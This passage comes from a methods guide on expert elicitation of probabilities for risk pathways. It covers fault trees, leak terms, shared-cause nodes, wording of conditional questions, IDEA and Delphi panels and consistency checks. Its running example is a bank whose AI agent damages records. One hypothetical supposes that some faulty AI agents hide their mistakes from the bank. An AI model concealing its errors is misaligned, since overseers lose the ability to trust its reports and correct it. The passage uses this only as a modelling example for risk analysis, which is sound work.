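The bank's three stages meet at an AND node. When the events are dependent, Vesely and colleagues require each one to be conditioned on all the events before it. This rules out asking about the backups given only weak checks.

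An OR node requires at least one of its events, and more than one may happen:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction removes the cases that the first two terms count twice. If A and B are independent, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

At an exclusive-choice node, exactly one of several alternatives is true, so their probabilities add up to 1. If the alternatives are B1 to Bn, the probability of a harm H is

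P(H) = P(B1) × P(H | B1) + … + P(Bn) × P(H | Bn)

The split between careful and careless banks is a node of this kind, and it gives 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.216 = 0.044.

Fault trees sometimes also use an "exclusive OR", which requires exactly one of its events to happen. Vesely and colleagues say that analysts can usually ignore the difference from an ordinary OR. For two independent routes with probabilities of 0.044 and 0.02, the ordinary OR gives 0.063 and the exclusive OR gives 0.062. But the difference matters for likely events. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, the ordinary OR gives 0.80 and the exclusive OR gives 0.50.

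### The leak term

Suppose the bank's experts put the leak term at 0.02, nearly half of the pathway's 0.044. Joining the two with an OR node raises the probability of losing the records to 0.063, and the expected loss from 4.4 million euros to 6.3 million. The leak also limits how much the bank can reduce its risk by working on the listed pathway. If the bank halves that pathway's total to 0.022, the overall probability falls only to 0.042, a drop of about a third.

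The leak matters more when the pathway's total probability is smaller. If an analyst multiplies eight stage probabilities and gets one in a million, a leak of one in ten thousand is a hundred times larger, and further work on the stages would be wasted.

Dependence between routes matters much less than dependence between stages. If the unlisted routes have a probability of 0.06 at careless banks and 0.01 at careful ones, their average is still 0.02, and the overall probability changes from 0.063 to 0.061.

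Leaving out the leak term has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is surely too low. Including it is open to the objection that nobody can study a route that nobody has thought of. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, treat such ignorance as a separate category, where an analyst cannot give a meaningful probability or even a range. The analyst can report the total with and without the leak term, so that readers see how much the total depends on it.

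Experts may find it easier to estimate the share of all such losses that would come from unlisted routes. If that share is x and routes seldom occur together, the leak is the listed total multiplied by x / (1 − x). For the bank, a leak of 0.02 corresponds to a share of 31%. To help estimate the share, the analyst can take an old list of routes and count how many later losses followed none of them.

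People tend to set the share for unlisted causes too low. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and, last, "all other problems". People imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Other groups saw the tree with three branches removed. They should have moved the cars from those branches to "all other problems", but they moved too few.

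People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8% and gave another 39% to three branches that another group did not see. That group should therefore have given "all other problems" about 47%, but gave it 14%. Experienced mechanics also saw full and shortened trees, and they raised the share by only half as much as they should have. The answers therefore depended on what the analyst happened to list. The comparison is between groups of people, not with repair records, so it doesn't prove that the full tree produced the right shares.

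Ofir, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found the same pattern. People who knew more about the subject adjusted more, but still not enough. An AI panel probably has less experience to draw on than the mechanics did, since a mechanic has seen many cars that wouldn't start.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree: the causes don't come to mind, people assign them to one of the remaining branches, or people trust the tree to be complete. They conclude that the failure to think of causes is a broad threat to fault-tree estimates, and that unclear branches add to the problem. An analyst can ask each expert to write down routes to the harm before showing them her own list.

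The number of items on the list also affects the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that the pull towards equal chances, which draws yes-or-no answers towards 0.50, also affects longer lists. With four named routes and "any other route", answers are pulled towards 20% each, and merging two of the named routes would change that to 25%. Similarly, Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two, as support theory would predict. The form of a question can matter too. When people judge whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they drift towards 1/2, but when they judge whether the week's hottest day will be Sunday, they drift towards 1/7. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* supports this effect but describes it as more dependent on context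 than expected, so there is no standard correction for it.

### Giving a shared cause its own node

The bank's third question is hard because the expert has to imagine a bank with a faulty agent and weak checks, infer what kind of bank that is, and then estimate the state of its backups. The analyst can make this easier by following Carlsmith's advice and adding the shared cause to the model, here as an exclusive-choice node. She asks how common careless banks are, and how likely each failing is at careless and at careful banks. If the stages are independent given the type of bank, the expert never has to assume an earlier failure. The analyst calculates the update with the formula, which avoids people's tendency to update too little.

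The simple chain needs three questions, but the version with two types of bank needs seven, which are one for the share of careless banks and two for each stage. With k types and n stages, the number is (k − 1) + k × n, so six stages and two types need 13. A second shared cause, such as whether the agent's supplier rushed its release, creates four combinations and raises the number for three stages to 15. The analyst can reduce the number by asking only once about any stage that the cause doesn't affect.

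A shared cause is worth its own node if it strongly affects at least two stages and an outsider could tell whether it is present. Its definition must not overlap with the stages. For example, if a "careless" bank is defined as one that has never tested its backups, the definition already contains much of S3. Defining it as a bank where "an outside audit in the past two years found overdue safety work" avoids this overlap.

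The analyst also needs to check that the node accounts for all the dependence between the stages. She can tell an expert that a bank is careless, then ask whether learning that its checks are weak would still change the expert's estimate of its backups. If it would, perhaps because one manager usually runs both, the stages have something else in common. Multiplying their probabilities within each type of bank would then give the wrong total, so the analyst has to ask about backups at a careless bank with weak checks.

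### Whether dividing makes estimates more accurate

Psychologists have studied this kind of questioning as "conditioned assessment". In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher compared it with direct questions in two experiments, in which graduate business students assessed probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions. In the conditioned version, the students gave probabilities conditional on a related event, and the researchers combined these with a formula. The students also repeated the questionnaire so that the researchers could measure how much their answers changed.

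The conditioned answers were steadier, and they were more accurate on a quadratic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under the simplest such score, giving a false statement a probability of 0.90 loses 0.81 points, and giving it 0.70 loses 0.49. Kleinmuntz and colleagues think the method worked because combining the answers reduced random errors and made the final probabilities less extreme. Both benefits come from averaging over the possible conditions. Multiplying stage probabilities involves no averaging, so the result supports giving a shared cause its own node more than it supports a long chain.

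The gain also depends on the figures involved. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derived an expression for the random error of a combined estimate and compared it with the error of a direct one. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let w be the share of careless banks, a the probability of bad backups at a careless bank, and b the probability at a careful one. If the expert's errors in these three answers are independent, with typical sizes e(w), e(a) and e(b), the typical error of the combined answer is roughly

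√[w² × e(a)² + (1 − w)² × e(b)² + (a − b)² × e(w)²]

Suppose that every answer, including a direct one, is typically off by 0.10. With w = 0.20, a = 0.60 and b = 0.10, the combined answer is off by 0.096, only slightly less than a direct answer. If careful and careless banks are equally common, the error falls to 0.087. But if a also exceeds b by 0.90, the error rises to 0.114, because any error in the share of careless banks is multiplied by 0.90. A shared-cause node can still be worth including in that case, since its main purpose is to get the dependence right.

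If each of n answers has a small, independent random error of r%, their product is typically off by about r × √n%. Three answers that are each off by 20% typically give a product that is off by about 35%, so dividing the pathway into three stages reduces random error only if a direct estimate would be off by more than 35%.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested multiplying estimated components, although the components were quantities instead of probabilities. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and asked about ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated its components, which a formula then multiplied. The error ratio is the larger of the estimate and the correct answer, divided by the smaller, so a ratio of 2 means the estimate was either twice or half the correct answer. The table gives the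 average ratios for six of the ten questions.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Divided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
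| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Dividing lowered the median error ratio from about 27 to 8.5 for the six quantities above a million, but raised it from 3.4 to 10.5 for the four small quantities. Most of the evidence of harm comes from the question about immigrants, the only one on which dividing did clearly worse when the questions are taken individually. People disagreed as much about the parts of that question as about its answer, and their median estimate of one part, the US population, was off by a factor of two. Dividing helped on the wheat question, whose parts were easier to estimate than the whole.

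MacGregor and Armstrong therefore advise dividing only when the quantity is both extreme and uncertain and its parts are easier to estimate. They expected very small numbers, such as the one-in-100-million chance of dying of botulism in a given year, to cause the same trouble as very large ones, but they didn't test any. By analogy, dividing should help more with a one-in-a-million catastrophe than with the bank's 0.044.

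Any panel can run their check on whether the parts are easier to estimate. They suggest trying the questions on about 20 people and comparing how widely the answers spread for the whole, for each part and for the recombined result. If the recombined answers spread more widely than the direct ones, the direct question is better. An analyst who tries this with a pathway should compare spreads as ratios, since a range from 0.01 to 0.04 is fourfold and one from 0.30 to 0.60 is only twofold. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a whole panel can neglect the same shared cause.

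Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. Those who broke the question into parts expected 33%, but 9% did.

### Few broad stages or many narrow ones

No experiment has found a best number of stages, and there may not be one. Andradóttir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, studied forecasts that average over several possible conditions. Earlier analyses had assumed, unrealistically, that people's answers stay equally precise as the analyst adds conditions. When Andradóttir and Bier let precision vary with the number of conditions, they found that dividing a forecast never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and in others helps only near a particular number of conditions.

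The analyst therefore has to decide stage by stage whether to split further. Vesely and colleagues recommend splitting failures only down to the level where data are obtainable. The bank might have records of how often its staff failed to restore a backup in a drill, but none of how often they lose the key. Splitting S3 between these two failures lets the analyst use the drill records for one half and keep using expert estimates for the other. Splitting a stage also makes sense when different people know about its two halves, or when a safeguard would stop only one of them.

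Without such a reason, splitting a stage adds another answer that may drift towards the middle of the scale, and another chance for the expert to underreact to the earlier stages. A broad stage such as "the bank's defences fail" is quick to ask about, but an expert may picture weak checks and forget that the backups must fail too.

Since neither choice is safe, the analyst should divide the same pathway in two different ways and elicit probabilities for each. MacGregor, in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also recommends making several estimates when possible, and warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. In the bank's case, one version could keep the three stages and the other merge the last two into "both defences fail". The correct probability for the merged stage, given a faulty agent, is 44 out of 200, or 0.22.

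Suppose an expert gives 0.20, 0.30 and 0.375 for the stages of a three-stage version, and 0.20 and 0.20 for a two-stage version. Her totals are 0.0225 and 0.04. The disagreement is entirely about the defences, because her last two answers in the three-stage version imply a probability of 0.30 × 0.375, or about 0.11, for the same event she gives 0.20 in the two-stage version. The analyst can ask what she pictured each time. She may have underreacted to the earlier failures in the three-stage version, or forgotten the backups in the two-stage version. The analyst should hear her reasons before suggesting a compromise, because MacGregor and Armstrong report from earlier work that people who see two conflicting estimates of their own tend to just settle on a value between them.

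Half the panel should start with one division and half with the other, because people who know their first total may steer their second towards it, as Carlsmith may have done.

### Signs of a bad division

Overlapping stages make the total too low if experts treat them as separate. Suppose the analyst adds a stage after S2, "no employee notices the damage on the first day". If the bank's checks already include its employees, the new stage has a conditional probability of 1 once S2 has happened. An expert who misses the overlap and gives the new stage 0.70 cuts the total from 0.044 to 0.031. When every expert gives a stage a probability close to 1, the analyst should check whether it repeats an earlier one.

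Treating an optional stage as required also lowers the total. Suppose that 30% of faulty agents hide their mistakes, and that the probability of weak checks is 0.75 for those agents and 0.25 for the rest. The average is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40, the same as before. If the analyst makes "the agent hides its mistakes" a stage and leaves the backups at 0.55, she gets 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.025. This estimate omits every loss caused by an agent that hid nothing. Hiding belongs at an exclusive-choice node, with a branch for each kind of agent.

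Sometimes another stage already accounts for a safeguard's failure. In S1, the bank puts a faulty agent to work, so the stage's probability of 0.20 already allows for any tests that failed to stop the agent. Adding a stage called "the tests miss the fault", with a probability of 0.50, would wrongly halve the total. To ask about the tests separately, the analyst has to change S1 to "the supplier delivers a faulty agent". That might have a probability of 0.40, and 0.40 × 0.50 is again 0.20.

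Double counting can also make the risk estimate too high. If some experts count an employee's destructive instruction as a fault in the agent, and others count it in the leak term, the same losses enter the overall probability twice. The analyst can catch this before the elicitation by describing a few hypothetical losses and asking the experts which route each belongs to.

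## Asking the conditional questions

Once the pathway is divided into stages, the analyst writes a question for each one. Small changes in wording can change what an expert pictures, and therefore how she answers. This is clearest in the third bank question.

### Wording the condition

An expert who knows all the figures in the bank example, including that one bank in five is careless, would still give different answers to the questions below, and each answer would be right for the question she heard. The last column multiplies her answer by 0.08, the correct probability that the agent is faulty and the checks are weak.

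| Wording of the third question | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that a bank's backups would fail to restore its records? | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| A bank has a faulty agent and weak checks but is otherwise average. How likely are bad backups? | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Testers plant a fault in a bank's agent and switch off its checks. How likely are bad backups? | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| You learn that a bank has weak checks. How likely are bad backups? | 0.40 | 0.032 |
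| You learn that a careless bank has a faulty agent and weak checks. How likely are bad backups? | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| You learn that a bank has a faulty agent and weak checks. How likely are bad backups? | 0.55 | 0.044 |

Only the last wording gives the correct total. The question about weak checks alone leaves out the faulty agent. A phrase such as "given the above" risks the same omission, because an expert on backups may have stopped thinking about the agent. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of ways to ask about dependence, includes model questions that restate the earlier findings and add the new one.

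The condition also has to make clear whether the expert observes the earlier stages or somebody brings them about. She learns nothing about how the bank is run from a fault that testers planted, so her estimate for the backups should stay at 0.20, but she can learn a good deal from a fault that the bank's own staff missed. "If the checks fail" could mean either, so "you learn that the checks are weak" is clearer.

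The question should also specify a date. A bank that discovers a faulty agent in March may well repair its backups in April, so the analyst should ask about the backups on the day the agent starts work. The date matters more when the stages are years apart. An event that must happen "by 2070", as in Carlsmith's premises, could happen in 2030 or in 2069, and the later stages might look very different in each case. The analyst can name a year or ask the expert to weight the possible years by how likely she thinks each one is.

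The expert should infer everything else about the bank herself. Describing it as "otherwise average" requires her to ignore what the two failures reveal, even though the wording sounds careful. Calling the bank careless is the opposite mistake, because it treats as certain a conclusion she should reach only with some probability.

Some published formats do hold everything else fixed. Werner and colleagues describe one for models in which several causes can each produce an effect on their own. Experts judge how likely the effect is when one cause is present and all the others are absent. In an experiment that Werner and colleagues cite, Zagorecki and Druzdzel let participants try out three causes of an invented anti-gravity effect in rocks. A version of this format that allowed for unlisted causes produced the most accurate answers, and ordinary conditional questions produced the least accurate.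 But the format assumes that the causes work independently. A faulty agent doesn't cause bad backups, so the format would not help here.

Before giving a number, the expert should write down what she would have learned from the earlier stages. For the third question she might write, "This bank let a faulty agent through and can't spot the damage, so it probably tests very little." In *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty*, Werner (2018) develops a fuller version, in which experts map out the scenarios behind a condition and share their reasoning before estimating anything. He applied his methods with experts on British universities and on terrorism risk. These case studies show that experts can do the exercise, but showing that it improves their estimates would take a comparison group. The best evidence that it might is the experiment in Bonn,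 where a hint to think about how the reports were produced removed most of the subjects' correlation neglect.

### Notation, counts and scales

The form of a question can also confuse an expert. In *Probabilities for a Probabilistic Network* (2001), Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues tried several forms on two Dutch specialists in oesophageal cancer, who had to supply hundreds of conditional probabilities for a computer model of the disease. Mathematical notation confused the specialists, especially what stood on each side of the bar in P(A | B).

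Asking for counts did not work either. The researchers asked the specialists to imagine 100 patients with a certain shape and length of tumour, but they couldn't, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Yet Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise using counts wherever possible in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, and counts reduced conjunction errors in the experiments on Linda and on heart attacks. These results are compatible if counts help only with cases that an expert can picture in large numbers. A bank auditor can probably imagine 100 banks with faulty agents, but nobody has experience of 100 worlds in which an AI system has escaped human control, so a plain "how likely" question may be better there.

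Van der Gaag and colleagues also tried gambles, in which the expert chooses between two lotteries until she finds them equally attractive. One lottery offered a two-week holiday if a patient's tumour was longer than 10 centimetres. The specialists found such bets hard to imagine, partly because they seemed unethical, and a bet that pays out after an AI catastrophe would be even stranger. The method was also far too slow.

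What worked was a short text with a scale beside it. The text described a patient and asked how likely a certain finding was. The scale ran from 0 to 100, with numbers on one side and words on the other:

| Words | Number |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

The specialists now gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, though the researchers spent about ten hours preparing for each two-hour interview. Of the 368 answers that could be compared with patient records, 68% fell within the margin of error. This was a loose test because the margins were 0.25 wide on average and the records came from the specialists' own patients. In the first trial, the model identified the stage of the cancer correctly for 51% of patients. After the researchers corrected some of the records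 and added three diagnostic tests to the model, it was correct for 85% of 156 patients.

The scale is less suitable for an AI pathway with unlikely stages, because it has no marks between 0 and 15. An expert can hardly distinguish 0.02 from 0.002 on it, although the difference changes the total tenfold. Words don't solve the problem, because the specialists took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, which covers both values. They read it this way because oncologists avoid telling patients that anything is impossible. Renooij suggests odds for rare events, since "1 in 500" is easier to think about than 0.002. Such a scale is most useful for a quick first pass, after which the analyst can spend more time on the answers that matter most.

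### Asking about the opposite case

An expert who has said how likely weak checks are at a bank with a faulty agent should also say how likely they are at a bank whose agent works properly. In the example the answers are 0.40 and 0.15. If she gives the same number twice, she is treating the agent as no evidence about the checks, and the analyst can ask whether she means that. Together with her 0.20 for a faulty agent, the two answers also imply a marginal probability of weak checks:

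0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.20

Of the 1,000 banks, 120 have a faulty agent but good checks, and 36 of those have bad backups. The probability of bad backups for these banks is therefore 0.30, compared with 0.55 in the third question, where the checks are weak.

Experts may have to work out such figures themselves, because published research often omits them. Van der Gaag and colleagues found papers that reported how common a symptom was among people with a disease, but not how common it was among people without the disease.

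Renooij recommends a different opposite question, which keeps the condition and reverses the event. The analyst asks how likely the backups are to work at the bank with two failures. An expert who said 0.55 for bad backups should now say 0.45. If she says 0.60, the two answers add up to more than 1, so at least one is too high.

### Questions about dependence

Statisticians have other ways of asking how strongly two things are connected, mostly for quantities such as height and weight. One is the conditional probability of exceedance. If a man is taller than the median, how likely is it that he is also heavier than the median? An answer of 0.50 means that height reveals nothing about weight. If the two quantities follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the answer should be

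1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of two thirds. The analyst can also ask for the correlation directly, for the probability that both quantities are high, or for a rating in words.

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six such methods in two experiments. Asking directly for the correlation gave the most accurate answers and did not lead to mathematical contradictions. According to Werner and colleagues, asking for a conditional probability ranked fourth for accuracy and among the worst for coherence, while asking for a joint probability was the least accurate. Business students with some training in statistics judged pairs such as height and weight or the prices of two shares.

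This looks like bad news for chained estimates, which depend on conditional probabilities. But correlations are a poor substitute when the stages are yes-or-no events. For two such events the correlation is

r = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

For the bank's faulty agents and weak checks, the correlation is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.25. Although most people would call that weak, it doubles the probability of weak checks from 0.20 to 0.40 when the agents are faulty. As with pairwise independence, the correlations for every pair of stages don't determine the total. If all three are 0.25, the total could be anything from 0 to 0.08, so the analyst would still need to ask the third conditional question.

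That question is harder than the ones in Clemen and colleagues' experiments because it has two conditions. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested questions with more conditions on nine graduate students and five researchers. The subjects estimated how power station emissions were related to fine dust in the air of Alabama. In one version, they estimated how often the dust level was above its median when emissions from one group of stations were above theirs, then when emissions from two groups were, and so on up to five groups. In the other version, they estimated a correlation and then the ratios of further correlations to it.

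The researchers converted all the answers into correlations, which run from −1 to 1. On the real data, the average error was 0.43 for the conditional questions and 0.23 for the ratios. On a second set of data with altered correlations, the errors were 0.49 and 0.46. The ratios did clearly better only on the real data. All of these errors are large for people who had received the data a week earlier. Errors tended to grow with the number of conditions, but the trend was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

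Werner and colleagues don't conclude that analysts should give up conditional questions. In the 53 case studies they reviewed, such questions were popular because the answers could go straight into the model. They point out that researchers have often tested correlation questions only on simple pairs, and that people improve at unfamiliar formats with training. They also cite an experiment by Moskowitz and Sarin, who gave people a table of joint probabilities to work with and found far fewer contradictions in their conditional answers. For the bank's first two stages, the completed table would look like this:

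| Of 1,000 banks | Weak checks | Good checks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Working agent | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An expert who fills in the table can use it to work out any conditional probability for the two stages, such as 120 / 800 for weak checks at a bank with a working agent.

A second format is also useful in itself. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging several judgements of a correlation can improve accuracy, whether they come from different experts or from different questions put to the same expert, though each added judgement helps less than the one before. For the bank, an analyst could first ask the expert for a direct conditional probability and have them fill in the table later.

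### Preparing the panel

A session starts with choosing the experts. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight people for a panel that meets, and advises against inviting someone who will simply defer to another member. Hemming and colleagues want a varied group, because earlier research found that nobody could tell in advance which experts would be reliable. Variety also matters for a pathway because the person who knows most about backups may know little about AI agents, and may not see what a faulty agent implies about a bank.

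The analyst then tries the questions out on a few people outside the panel, a step that PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes in its guidance. Misunderstandings, such as the one over payments in a study of ransomware, are easiest to fix if they are found at this stage.

Training should include practice questions with known answers, so that the experts learn how far off their estimates are. At least one should be conditional. For example, the facilitator, who runs the session, might ask how often it rains in the panel's city on the day after a rainy day, and then how often it rains there on any day. Written instructions may not be enough. O'Hagan reports that the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a remote elicitation failed after experts either didn't read the emailed instructions or didn't understand them.

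Analysts disagree about when to hand out background material. O'Hagan recommends a dossier that everyone reads beforehand, because people otherwise rely on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold it until the experts have given their first answers, because experts may anchor on its numbers. Conditional questions give a further reason to wait, since most statistics on backups will describe backups in general, and an expert who has just read that 20% of them fail may have trouble moving far from 20%. Definitions and criteria still have to come first.

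### The IDEA session

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Its developers first worked on biosecurity for the Australian government and later tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency.

Each expert first answers alone and in private. When the question is about a quantity, she gives four numbers. For the third bank question they might be these:

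1. Realistically, what is the lowest number of such banks, out of 1,000, that would have bad backups? (250)
2. Realistically, what is the highest number? (700)
3. What is your best guess? (550)
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest? (80%)

The bounds come first so that the expert considers the evidence for both a low figure and a high one before settling on a best guess. If she started with the best guess, she would probably anchor on it and make the interval too narrow. The word "realistically" discourages useless bounds such as 0 and 1,000.

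She also chooses her own level of confidence, whereas some other methods ask for a 95% interval. In a classroom exercise, O'Hagan asked people to imagine they were taxi drivers and to state a journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, or one they were almost sure of not exceeding. Whichever question came first, the average answer was about 90 minutes. People seem to have a rough idea of "very likely" that doesn't change with the percentage. The class was small, but the result supports letting the expert set her bounds first and then asking how confident she is that the truth lies between them. Hemming and colleagues limit the confidence to between 50% and 100%, since a level below 50% would mean she thinks the truth probably lies outside her interval.

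The fourth number makes sense here because somebody could measure the share of banks with bad backups. For a single event, such as one named bank losing its records this year, the IDEA developers drop the fourth number and ask the expert only for a lowest, a highest and a best probability, since few people can say how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

The facilitator then shows everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss them without having to agree. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and to reveal when two people have understood a question differently. For conditional questions, the facilitator should begin with what each expert wrote about the earlier stages. If one person wrote "probably a careless bank" and another wrote "nothing, the systems are separate", that difference probably explains the gap between their numbers. Afterwards each expert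 answers again in private, and the analyst combines the second answers.

According to Hemming and colleagues, a single discussion of this kind makes the answers more accurate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 people in eight groups, working remotely, estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Such tests show that the procedure works for questions with known outcomes, but they did not involve chains of conditional questions.

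### SHELF and Delphi

The SHELF protocol also starts with private answers and a discussion, but the experts then agree on a single set of answers that represents what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. The group can also judge from this observer's point of view whether two quantities are independent. When a formula combines separate answers, as in IDEA, there is no such observer, and O'Hagan notes that the analyst or the client then has to make any assumption of independence.

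If the quantities are dependent, SHELF's standard method is to ask the experts, for each pair, how likely it is that both will be above their medians or both below. With three or more quantities, the answers can be inconsistent, and the facilitator has to help the experts fix them. O'Hagan prefers to avoid this by finding independent quantities. In a workshop he ran on long-term illness among people over 85, the experts estimated only the percentage change in the illness rate by 2035. The analysts took the current rate and the future population from existing data and treated all three quantities as independent. Giving the bank's carelessness its own node applies the same idea.

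In a classical Delphi study, the experts never meet, but answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one. This protects junior members from pressure by senior ones, but it works poorly for conditional questions if the summary contains only numbers. Suppose one of six experts realises that two failures point to a careless bank and answers 0.55, while the others stay near 0.20. The summary makes her look like an outlier, and she may move towards the rest. An analyst who uses Delphi should circulate the experts' written reasons as well.

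Nobody has shown which procedure is best for conditional questions. O'Hagan writes that there is essentially no research on which judgements about two quantities experts make most reliably. This slightly overstates the gap, because Clemen and colleagues ran experiments, though with students and everyday pairs of quantities. For estimating a pathway, IDEA has the advantage that experts hear each other's reasons and can still disagree. This matters because a panel that settles on one wrong view of the condition will look more certain than it should.

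### Order, number and fatigue

The order of the questions can affect the answers. O'Hagan asked people on his courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both. An expert who has just given 0.20 for backups in general might similarly give too low an answer for backups at a bank with two failures. The total doesn't require the marginal probabilities of the second and third stages, so the analyst can ask for them last and use them only as a check. The conditional answers could then raise the marginal ones, but this would not affect the total.

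Van der Gaag and colleagues grouped questions that had the same condition, so that their specialists didn't have to keep imagining new patients. Questions about a pathway should be grouped the same way, with two questions about a bank with a faulty agent and weak checks placed together, for example.

Advice on the number of questions varies widely. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 in a day of meetings, and Renooij says a session should last no longer than an hour. Van der Gaag's specialists answered more than 150 questions in an hour, but they only marked a scale, and the researchers had told them that rough answers would do. They did not have to give bounds or write down reasons.

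A pathway with n stages needs n questions for the chain. Adding one opposite case and one marginal probability for every stage after the first brings the total to 3n − 2. That is 7 questions for the bank and 16 for a six-stage pathway, which take about a day. An analyst with several pathways can use the quick scale first and keep the full questions for the stages where the ratio between answers is largest. Remote sessions allow more questions, but people who lose interest may drop out.

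### A script for the bank

The facilitator reads out the definitions, answers questions about them, and goes through the following steps. For each number, the experts privately write down their lowest, highest and best estimates, and how confident they are in the range.

1. "Picture 1,000 banks of this size. On 1 January each of them gives an AI agent access to its accounts. At how many does the agent have a fault that damages records?"
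2. "Now you learn that a bank has put such an agent to work. Nobody planted the fault. Write down what this tells you about the bank. Then picture 1,000 banks about which you have learned the same thing. At how many would the checks raise no alarm within 24 hours of the first wrongly deleted record?"
3. "You learn that a bank has put a faulty agent to work and also that its checks would raise no alarm within 24 hours. Nobody arranged either failure. Write down what the two together tell you. Of 1,000 such banks, how many have backups that, on the day the agent starts work, would not restore the records?"
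4. "At another bank the agent is faulty, but the checks would raise the alarm in time. Of 1,000 such banks, how many have backups that would not restore the records?"
5. "At a third bank the agent works properly. Of 1,000 such banks, how many have checks that would miss this sort of damage?"
6. After a break: "Think again of all 1,000 banks from the first question. How many have checks that would miss the damage? How many have backups that would not restore the records?"

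The facilitator collects the answers before anyone speaks. An expert who knew the true figures would give best guesses of 200, 400, 550, 300 and 150, and then 200 for both parts of the last step. An expert who answers 200 every time either believes the failures are unrelated or hasn't considered the conditions, and her notes from the second and third steps should show which.

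## Checking answers for consistency and repairing them

An expert who gives only the three answers that the chain needs can't contradict herself. Any three probabilities multiply to a possible total, so 0.20, 0.30 and 0.375 look as sound as 0.20, 0.40 and 0.55. To find a mistake, the analyst needs redundant answers, meaning ones that the expert's other answers already determine. The script for the bank collects several of these but omits the most useful one, the total: "Of the first 1,000 banks, how many have a faulty agent, weak checks and bad backups?"

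### Five checks

Suppose the expert who gave 0.20, 0.30 and 0.375 answers some extra questions. She thinks that 60 of the 1,000 banks have all three failings. She puts the probability of weak checks at 0.20 for any bank and 0.15 for a bank whose agent works properly. For a bank with weak checks, she puts the probability of a faulty agent at 0.40. For a bank with a faulty agent, she puts the probability that both defences fail at 0.20. The analyst can now run five consistency checks.

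1. The stages should multiply to the total she stated directly: P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) = P(S1 and S2 and S3). Her product is 0.0225, but she stated 0.06.
2. A marginal probability should be the weighted average of its conditional ones: P(S2) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) + P(not S1) × P(S2 | not S1). The right-hand side is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.18, and she stated 0.20.
3. Bayes's rule should hold in both directions: P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) = P(S2) × P(S1 | S2). Each side is the probability of a faulty agent and weak checks together. Her left-hand side is 0.06 and her right-hand side is 0.08.
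4. The total should be no larger than the probability of the least likely stage. Her 0.06 is below 0.20, so she passes.
5. Another division of the pathway should agree with the first: P(S2 and S3 | S1) = P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2). This is the earlier disagreement between her two-stage and three-stage versions, 0.20 against 0.11.

Small gaps may be due only to rounding. If an expert rounds each of three answers down by 10%, their product is about a quarter too low. That could explain the gaps in the second and third checks, but not a direct estimate of the total that is 2.7 times the product.

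With several redundant answers, the analyst can also see where the mistake probably lies. If the expert raised her 0.30 to 0.40 and her 0.375 to 0.55, the second and third checks would agree exactly and the other two gaps would shrink. This suggests she underreacted to the earlier failures.

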